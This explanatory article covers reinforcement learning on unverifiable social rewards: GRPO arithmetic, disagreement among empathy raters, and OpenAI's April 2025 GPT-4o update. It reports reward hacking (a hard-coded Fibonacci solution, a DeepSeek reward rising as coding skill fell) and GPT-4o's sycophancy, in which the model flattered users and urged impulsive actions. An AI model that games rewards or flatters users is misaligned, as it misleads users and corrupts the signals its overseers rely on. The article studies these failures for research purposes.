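# Training dialogue models on social rewards that cannot be verified

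## Rewards that can be checked and rewards that cannot

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and training adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Since late 2024 this has been one of the main ways of improving large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a few lines of code can check whether an answer is right.

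Many conversations have no correct answer to check a reply against. People ask chatbots for comfort after a death, help wording an apology, or a view on a quarrel with a sister. A reply can be tactful or clumsy, but sensible people disagree about which it is. Developers who want a model to handle these conversations better still need a numerical reward to train it on. They take it from users' approval, another language model's rating, or the mood of a simulated person. The model then gets better at whatever raises the reward, which may or may not make it better at conversation.

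### How a score changes a model

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random, so asking the same question four times can produce four different replies. Researchers call the model a policy because it is a rule for choosing what to say next. A rollout is one complete attempt, whether a single answer or a whole conversation.

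Training exploits the randomness. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert summarises the procedure as a loop in which developers sample several answers to several questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat. Each adjustment changes the model's internal parameters so that the tokens of the correct answers become slightly more probable. One round changes very little, so developers run thousands. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 rounds. Each round sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

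The older way to teach a model a skill is to give it examples to copy. Reinforcement learning instead scores the replies the model already produces, so it needs no examples of good ones. This is a large part of its appeal for social skills, because few people could write the ideal condolence, but many feel able to say which of two is better.

### A problem with a known answer

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking a model's output against a known answer, a test or a rule. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In Lambert's example, the model is asked to add up all the prime numbers below 20. It reasons through the problem and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program then extracts that answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise.

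For programming, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on inputs with known correct outputs. For example, a Fibonacci function should return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Lambert, who worked on the paper that coined the term RLVR, recalls that the team nearly called it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They preferred "verifiable" because many different correct programs can pass the same test, so there is no single true answer to match.

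The reward in the primes problem depends only on the final answer, not on the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before answering. A model that left out 2 and 7 and wrongly counted 9 as a prime would also arrive at 77 and get a reward of 1. Such flukes matter less over millions of attempts, because sound methods reach right answers more often than unsound ones. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a model trained this way, with no human examples of reasoning to copy, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students. During training its answers grew longer, and it began checking and revising its own work, though nobody had explicitly taught it to.

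### From scores to pushes

A reward of 0.75 could be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so training has to compare each reward with what the model normally achieves on that prompt. The difference, after scaling, is called the advantage. Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Two algorithms dominate, and they differ mainly in where the comparison comes from. PPO (proximal policy optimization, from 2017) trains a second network to predict how much reward the model can expect from any point in its reply. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, which is expensive, and the prediction is hard to make when a model may withdraw on page five what it wrote on page one. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, does without it. The algorithm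 samples a group of replies to the same prompt and measures each against the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the usual formula, which is the square root of the rewards' average squared distance from the group mean. Every token in a reply then gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a clumsy phrase or a good one. PPO and GRPO both limit how far one update can move the model, and both usually penalise it for drifting from an earlier version of itself. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on one mathematics benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO used its common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. The choice between them depends largely on computing resources.

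If a model answers the primes question four times and gets it right, wrong, right, wrong, the mean reward is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1, −1.

The same model is then asked to write a short message to a colleague whose father has died. It produces four messages. The first is two plain sentences of sympathy. The second adds a warm memory of the father and an offer to bring dinner on Thursday. The other two fall between these. A second language model, acting as judge, scores each message between 0 and 1.

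| Attempt | Reward | Distance from group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, first answer | 1 | +0.50 | +1 |
| Sum, second answer | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Sum, third answer | 1 | +0.50 | +1 |
| Sum, fourth answer | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Condolence, plain | 0.70 | −0.05 | −1.41 |
| Condolence, with dinner | 0.80 | +0.05 | +1.41 |
| Condolence, third | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Condolence, fourth | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

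The judge found the messages almost equally good. After the division, though, the gap between the plain message and the warm one pushes on the model at least as hard as the gap between a right sum and a wrong one. This is how the formula works by design: whatever the scores, dividing by their spread stretches or shrinks them to a standard size. (Some software divides by one less than the group size when it averages the squares, a choice that *OR Else* (2026) lists among the things that affect the estimate. The figures then become 0.87 and 1.22 and the comparison between them stays as it was.)

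Suppose a second judge scores restraint more highly. It gives the plain message 0.80 and the warm one 0.70, and gives the other two the same scores as the first judge did. The plain message's advantage is now +1.41 and the warm one's is −1.41, so training makes the plain message more common, whereas under the first judge it would have become rarer. Neither judge's scores are demonstrably wrong, since some mourners would be glad of dinner on Thursday and others would dread the visit. Two programs that check responses against the answer 77 cannot produce conflicting rewards in this way.

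*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes how even a single language model used as a judge can score the same content differently when only its presentation changes, and works out how such errors affect GRPO. Suppose the first judge's scores are the true ones, and each individual score has a normally distributed error, as the paper assumes, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The plain message then gets an advantage of the wrong sign about one time in eight. With a standard deviation of 0.10, this happens more than one time in four. The two messages whose true scores equal the average are as likely to be pushed up as down. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. That variance is 0.25 for the four sums and 0.00125 for the four condolences, so the minimum noise is 200 times higher for the condolences,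 other things being equal.

Leaving out the division easily fixes part of this problem. The sums then get advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, while the condolences get only −0.05 and +0.05, which seems about right for such a slight difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this change on open-ended tasks with a noisy learned reward and found that the replies became both better and more varied. Where the reward was all-or-nothing and free of noise, the division made little difference. But leaving it out changes only the size of the advantages, so a judge with the opposite taste would still reverse their signs.

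Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards is reasonable when answers can be checked. If only one of sixteen answers to a hard sum is right, that answer gets an advantage of nearly +3.9, and a rare success on a hard problem is worth reinforcing strongly. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. An answer that scores differently from the rest is usually informative when it is marked against an answer key, but when a judge is scoring condolences, the difference may be due to an accident of phrasing.

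Training may also make a model's answers less varied. In a simplified mathematical model of GRPO, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when several kinds of answer are equally good, one kind ends up dominating unless they start out evenly matched. This hardly matters for arithmetic, where any correct method will do. But if real training on condolence letters behaved the same way, the model could end up writing much the same letter to every mourner, even if the judge scoring the letters were perfectly fair.

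### What a checker supplies

In the primes example, someone worked out the answer, 77, before training began, so assigning a reward of one or zero only takes a comparison. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are far easier to check than to do (a sudoku takes an hour to fill in and a minute to check), and that people can make checking even easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. This preparation can take a lot of work. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using a language model to write programs that generated candidate tests for 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public. The team discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then chose from the rest those that caught known faulty solutions.

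The same team left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because it found their correctness hard to determine. But a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and Lambert mentions earlier work that trained models on such proofs. So a program may be able to check some answers within a subject but not others, and this can depend on the form in which someone asks for the answer.

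Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A language model that scores condolences does rather well by these criteria. It is fast, it can score thousands of messages in parallel, and it returns a graded number, whereas the sum gets only a one or a zero. This convenience helps explain why such judges are so tempting. But there is no agreement about what makes a good condolence, and without it nobody can establish how closely the model's scores track quality.

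Resistance to gaming is not a separate item on Wei's list, but a checker used in training needs it. A test can track quality very well on ordinary answers and stop doing so once a model has had a million attempts at finding answers that score well without being good. An exact comparison with 77 is much harder to game than a judge's preference for warm, fluent prose.

### Attempts that can be repeated

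Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that it must allow a great many parallel attempts from an identical, replayable starting point. A thousand copies of a model can work on the same missing feature in their own copies of a program, but they cannot all try the same checkout page on Amazon, because Amazon will detect the bots and block them. Patel offers this as one reason why models had been slower to learn to operate ordinary computer programs than to write code, although success is easy to check in both cases. This reason is plausible, and Patel also names two others: the scarcity of good visual training data and the amount of memory that video takes up.

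Patel's other examples are building a business, winning a court case and getting a candidate elected, where the result arrives after months or years and nobody can rerun events to find out which move made the difference. A conversation with a real person is shorter, but it cannot be rerun either. GRPO needs several replies to the same situation and a score for each, but once a grieving colleague has read one message of condolence, nobody can try a different one in the same situation. Whether the message helped may not be clear for weeks. By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1* uses 16 attempts per question, and Lambert remarks that RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

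This second obstacle would remain even if all mourners agreed about what makes a good condolence and rated messages honestly on a scale from 0 to 1, because no one could collect their ratings of millions of alternative messages.

### Substitutes for a checker

Developers therefore build a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the quality they want.

One widely used substitute is a reward model, which learns to score outputs from human or machine judgments. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give that reply the higher score. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that one reply beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Scores have meaning only in such comparisons, so a reward of 2 doesn't measure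 how much comfort a reply gives. Training a policy against a model of people's preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it was used on chatbots before RLVR was. Once trained, the reward model can score replies without a person reading them, so RLHF can train on many more replies than people could judge.

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to score a reply or compare two, so it needs no extra training. Developers can make the prompt more precise by adding a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, that the judge marks one by one. Using a judge or a rubric still leaves open whose taste the scores should reflect, and human raters often disagree about that.

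One substitute can also be built on another. For general helpfulness, *DeepSeek-R1* used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of replies in which a language model, DeepSeek-V3, had picked the winners. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the replies shuffled, because judges tend to favour a position, and the team kept only pairs with a clear gap in the averaged verdict. The team also kept the winners and losers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer long answers. Even with these precautions, the policy was trained on a prediction of another model's preferences rather than on the judgments of users.

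The method worked by the available measures. During the last stage of training, which introduced these preference rewards, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended replies, while its result on the AIME competition barely changed. However, a language model scores both open-ended benchmarks by comparing replies, and DeepSeek-V3 had picked its winners using Arena-Hard's own prompt format. A good part of the gain may be real, but the benchmarks cannot separate that part from what the model gained by learning to write replies that such judges score highly.

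Beyond a single reply, none of these methods solves the problem that a conversation can't be repeated. To repeat longer exchanges, developers use a user simulator, a language model that plays the other person during training. A simulated mourner can receive the same opening sixteen times and answer each version with no memory of the others. This makes the conversation repeatable, but the policy then learns what works on the simulator rather than on real people.

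### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises the proxy reward without improving the quality the reward stands for. A model can do this without intending to. If the scoring procedure overrates some feature of a reply, replies with that feature get positive advantages, and training makes them more common. Lambert notes that early RLHF systems drifted towards longer answers in this way, for marginal gains in people's preference rankings.

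DeepSeek's team found that the reward from their helpfulness model kept rising during training while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. They responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, and they refused to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pure reinforcement learning remains an open challenge for tasks, such as writing, where nobody can build a reliable reward. The team caught the problem through a measure of programming and had no independent measure of helpfulness to compare with the reward, so a loss of tact alone would not have changed their Codeforces results.

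Verifiable rewards can be exploited in the same way. A program that stores the answers 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and returns nonsense for everything else, passes all three tests for the Fibonacci function and earns the full reward. Checkers can also reject correct answers, for example by giving 0 to one in an unexpected format. *Rate or Fate?* studies RLVR under both false positives and false negatives, and treats LLM judges as subject to the same kinds of error. The two kinds of reward therefore differ in degree. Lambert judges that models are robust to over-optimization in mathematics and code. A test that can be exploited is also straightforward to fix. If we add a check that the function returns 13 for input 7, the program with stored answers fails. No similar test can be added for the condolence, so the only further check is another opinion.

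Researchers currently disagree about how much the difference matters in practice. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that there is a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. Their evidence comes from AI research, where expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by frontier agents. This is a first result in one field, and the evaluation did not test conversation. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly as models improve.

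## Raters judging empathy: why social quality has no agreed measure

If a condolence can only be checked against other opinions, a reward for tact depends on how much those opinions agree. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement for empathy by comparing how experts, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and language models rated the same 200 text conversations.

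In each conversation, one party describes a problem, such as a worry at work, and a human supporter replies. The 200 conversations come from four collections, 50 from each. Some consist of one Reddit post and one reply, while others are live chats with a median of 13 turns. Each collection has its own framework, which is a set of questions with a rating scale, and the four frameworks have 21 questions in total. In EPITOME, raters judge on a three-point scale whether a reply explores the other person's experiences and feelings. In Perceived Empathy, they use a seven-point scale to judge whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated or cared for. Some of the questions in Lend an Ear cover faults, such as giving unsolicited advice or turning the conversation to oneself. Empathetic Dialogues has one question on empathy as a whole, one on relevance and one on fluency.

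The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each expert and each of three models gave 1,050 ratings, and the crowdworkers gave 2,844 in total. The main results for models come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose prompt included three examples with experts' scores.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read the same 100 replies, and each calls 80 of them appropriate. They give the same verdict on 74. That sounds respectable, but two people who said "appropriate" 80% of the time without reading anything would both say yes to about 64 replies (0.8 × 0.8) and both say no to about 4 (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone therefore gives 68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

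kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The two raters agree on 74 replies, but they accept 67 of these and reject only 7. Each rater rejects 20 replies, and the other accepts 13 of those, so they hardly agree about which replies are bad, and a reward has to identify those replies. If each rater had accepted only 50 replies and they had still agreed on 74, kappa would be 0.48.

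For scales with several points, Kumar and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which penalises disagreement by the square of the distance between two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2.

Kappa can also be low because the raters gave nearly every item the same label. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how models use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

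### What experts agree on

In the empathy study, weighted kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The table shows some of the 21 questions. The first column of figures gives the median kappa across the three expert pairs, and the other two compare the experts' median rating with Gemini's and with the crowd's.

| What the raters judged | Expert and expert | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
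|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicates an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

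Experts agreed most about behaviour that is visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply communicated understanding, which requires guessing what the supporter meant and how the other person took it. One exception was "would make the person feel understood", which sounds subjective but still reached an agreement of 0.60. However, the experts' answers to eight of the nine questions in that framework overlapped so heavily that they may have been recording the same general impression for all eight.

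Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, and on 15 of the 21 questions it reached the experts' median agreement with one another. It tended to agree with the experts more on questions where they agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67, against 0.17 for the crowd). So the model was reliable roughly where the experts were, with exceptions such as dismissed emotions. This doesn't mean Gemini is better than an expert, because the study compared it with the median of three experts, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with each other individually.

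The crowdworkers' median agreement with the experts was 0.33, and they gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's particular trouble as everyone's. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the other three saw it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration and demonstrating understanding.

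Agreement is also often only moderate on the paired comparisons that reward models learn from. *TaP* (2025) reports that annotators comparing answers to general prompts agreed nearly 80% of the time, above the 60–75% it cites for comparison. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, against 6% expected from uniform guessing, and all three differed on 8%, against 38%. The paper calls this a high level of consistency, but uniform guessing is a lenient baseline. In the example of the 100 replies, using it would lower chance agreement from 68 to 50 and raise kappa from 0.19 to 0.48. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators were unanimous on about a quarter of items, and an LLM judge matched people best on those.

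### Many good replies to one remark

Part of the difficulty in measuring conversation has been poor measures. In the mid-2010s, researchers often scored a chatbot by how many words its reply shared with the reply a person had actually given, using formulas from machine translation, of which BLEU is the best known. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a friend suggests going to see a movie. The recorded human reply turns the idea down in favour of something active, while the chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are acceptable, but they share no words, so the chatbot gets a BLEU score of 0.

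Liu and colleagues had 25 volunteers rate replies from 1 to 5. The volunteers broadly agreed about which replies were good. When the researchers split them into two random halves, the halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95. But on Twitter conversations, the best overlap score correlated at only 0.36 with the volunteers' ratings, and on technical-support chats no formula correlated significantly.

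Researchers then trained models to predict people's ratings. The model in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) tracked human judgment far better than word overlap did, but *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser, 2017) notes that it tended to favour generic replies. The review also describes early reward formulas for reinforcement learning. One added up how similar each turn was to the one before, how much a speaker's successive remarks differed, and how unlikely the remark was to draw a dull answer such as "I don't know". Another counted the turns spent on one topic, the new words introduced and the length of the conversation.

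The three-part formula produced conversations that were longer, more varied and better overall. But because it rewards length and new words, it would score a rambling exchange above two sentences of sympathy. It would also reward a chatbot that a distressed person had to correct six times.

An LLM judge can accept both answers to the movie invitation because it doesn't need to compare them with a recorded reply. But someone still has to decide whose standard it should use to score them.

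### Standards that shift

The standard for an empathetic reply depends partly on who is speaking. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. As a friend, the model agreed more with the poster's version of events and offered fewer other ways to see them, and as a therapist it did the reverse. Someone complaining about a sister might reasonably want a friend to take their side and a therapist to hold back. Chi and colleagues accept that agreement can be right in context, so a judge that always rewarded or always punished it would be wrong some of the time.

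How people give and judge support also varies by culture. *Cultural differences in explicit and implicit support provision* reports that European Americans gave friends more emotional support than Japanese participants did (average ratings of 4.20 versus 3.07), while Japanese participants gave more attentiveness, a less explicit kind of help (3.84 versus 3.15). *"Directive Approach" for Chinese Clients Receiving Psychotherapy* reviews research in which Chinese participants rated comforting messages that dwell little on the other person's feelings more highly than Americans did. A framework that gives points for validating emotions, as Lend an Ear does, would give such messages lower scores.

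The broadest evidence on cultural variation shows both differences and agreement between societies. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 kinds of behaviour in 10 situations, such as laughing in a library. Societies that put care and liberty above purity and loyalty were more permissive overall, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Over twenty years, crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, and flirting less acceptable in most. Yet all societies ranked the behaviours similarly from most to least appropriate, and Eriksson and colleagues call the variation between societies relatively small. For example, people across the world would advise against kissing in a job interview. The survey can't show whether they would agree as closely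 on finer matters, such as the wording of a condolence.

People within one country differ too. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), annotators largely agreed on whether a text was in African American Language (a kappa of 0.75 after the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no). They agreed much less on whether the text was appropriate (a kappa of 0.19), which the paper attributes to personal attitudes to language.

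### Later effects and other people's feelings

A rater sees a reply but usually not what happens next. Pourmand, Lawley and Lehman (2021), in *Cultural differences in stress and affection following social support receipt*, asked 163 students in the United States and Singapore to reconstruct two days, episode by episode. After support that built up their self-esteem, American students tended to report less stress in the next episode, and Singaporean students more. The samples were small and the result is a correlation, so the study doesn't establish that the support affected stress. It does suggest that the same kind of support can be followed, a few hours later, by less stress in one group and more in another. The effects of a reply on someone's mental health may take months to appear.

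The person a reply is meant for may also judge it differently from an observer. In the Perceived Empathy collection, the people who had described their troubles also rated the replies they received. On the six questions Kumar and colleagues could compare, those ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd's and only 0.11 with those of the experts, whose agreement set the benchmark. The researchers suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both rate generously out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement. Kappa also drops when one group scores everything higher, even if both rank the replies the same way, so 0.11 may overstate the gap. Even so, the experts' ratings were a poor guide to how the recipients said they felt.

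Recipients are the best authority on whether they felt understood, but it's less clear that they, or other untrained readers, can tell whether a reply was good for them. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to rate a sample of the GPT-5.6 replies. Two clinically trained raters had both marked 30 instances of endorsement, meaning the reply adopted the poster's interpretation or moral judgment, or heightened the emotion. The majority of lay raters caught 18 of them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the lay raters gave the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, which is nearly the same. A reward based on such ratings would barely change when a model sided with the user. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether siding with the user does harm.

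### Error and real difference

Some disagreement arises because individual raters are inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. If people choose the reply they usually prefer with the same probability in every comparison, that probability is 80%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Even a perfect model of their usual preferences would then predict only about 80% of their choices.

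Raters also disagree because they hold different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model replies to invented messages about mental health, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It was 0.20 for empathy and 0.09 for how well a reply set out the limits of an AI. On the second measure, one psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and a colleague gave 163 of those replies a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if a reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional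 help.

Averaging treats these two kinds of disagreement alike. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Across all the questions, a single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of 0.27, and the average of the three had 0.53. By the same formula, the average of thirty similar psychiatrists would have 0.92. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a similar increase for counselling experts, from 0.20–0.26 for one rater to 0.79–0.84 for averages on most scales. Where the disagreement is random error, averaging improves the measurement because the errors cancel and the average approaches what the raters have in common.

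Where disagreement reflects real differences, the average becomes just as stable, but it may not match anyone's view. The two psychiatrists' ratings of 4 and 2 average to 3, a score neither thinks the reply deserves. The scores from the two judges of condolences described earlier, one fond of warmth and the other of restraint, average to 0.75 for all four messages, so the model would learn nothing from them. If instead 60% of mourners welcomed an offer of dinner and 40% dreaded it, the average would favour the offer, and the model would learn to make it to everyone. Collecting more ratings would only make that result more certain. Telling the judge something about the mourner would help, because the model could then learn from part of the disagreement.

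### Where agreement is good enough

Social quality may still have an objective measure. Chi and colleagues' two trained raters reached a kappa of 0.80 on how soothing a reply was and 0.69 on whether it offered another way of seeing things. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, a co-author of the empathy-judging study, argues that empathic communication is a skill with patterns that people and models can learn. The experts in that study had little training in the frameworks, so more training might have improved their agreement further.

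Models can also predict shared norms well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on how appropriate Americans would on average find 555 combinations of behaviour and setting. The model's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the real averages and were closer to them than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. This comparison favours the model a little, because the participants were giving their own opinions, not guessing the average. The model also made some odd errors, such as rating reading in church 2.7 out of 9 when people gave it 6.4. The later models tested made similar errors, so averaging the estimates of several models wouldn't remove the errors they share.

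The psychiatrists' low agreement is harder to reconcile with these results, but two differences between the studies probably explain much of it. Kumar and colleagues mostly asked what a reply did, whereas several of the psychiatrists' questions were about how safe or adequate it was, which depends partly on what the rater thinks an AI should be doing at all. For three of the four collections, Kumar and colleagues also deliberately included conversations that the crowd had rated very high or very low. The psychiatrists read replies from four recent models, which may have been closer in quality, and reliability falls when the replies are more alike.

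A developer could reasonably use an LLM judge to reward the behaviours that experts recognise consistently. But the supporters in the empathy study were people who had not been trained to score well with the judge. Visible behaviours are easy to agree on because they show in the wording, and a model can learn to produce the wording alone. Gemini matched the experts best, at 0.86, on whether a supporter encouraged the other person to say more. A model trained on that score might learn to respond attentively, or it might only learn to add a question to the end of every condolence.

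## ChatGPT in April 2025: users' approval as a reward

A developer can have a chatbot's users judge its replies instead of experts or crowdworkers. ChatGPT's users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI added these marks to the rewards it used to train a new version of its model GPT-4o. The new version reached all users by 25 April, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later because it was noticeably sycophantic. It told people what they wanted to hear, even when it was untrue or against their interests.

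OpenAI's main account of what happened is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### Adding up several rewards

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, so an answer that does badly on one can make up for it on another.

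The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not publish the reward signals' weights or explain what the primary signal measured.

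An invented example shows how this could happen. Someone has quarrelled with their sister and asks whether to send her an angry message. A candid reply suggests that the sister may have had her reasons and advises waiting a day. A flattering reply calls the anger justified and the message brave. The primary signal gives the candid reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.74. Their scores for users' approval are 0.50 and 0.90, and their scores for friendliness are 0.50 and 0.80. The reward is the weighted average of these three scores.

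| Weight on primary signal | Weight on approval | Weight on friendliness | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | **0.800** | 0.740 |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.740 | **0.772** |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | **0.770** | 0.756 |
| 90% | 0 | 10% | **0.770** | 0.746 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.740 | **0.762** |

Giving approval 20% of the weight puts the flattering reply ahead. Any weight above about 13% would do so, because the candid reply scores only 0.06 higher on the primary signal, while the flattering reply scores 0.40 higher on approval. At a weight of 10%, neither approval nor friendliness changes the winner by itself, but the two together do, so a team that tested each change separately would not see the flattering reply win.

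Under GRPO, a flattering reply that scored only slightly higher than the others could change the model as much as one that scored far higher, as in the condolences example. OpenAI did not name the algorithm it used.

OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report any experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs was, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from earlier that week, describes such feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models.

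GPT-4o may already have had this tendency before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, weeks before the update, from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The thumbs signal therefore probably strengthened an existing tendency.

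### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the new model on sets of test prompts, checks its safety, and has experienced staff talk to it. It also runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The April model did well on most of the test prompts, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

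Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

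Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises the same New York Times investigation, for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. According to this summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled the team because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

The A/B test was a weak check on this model because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. If flattery raises users' approval, it raises both the reward in training and the model's results in the test.

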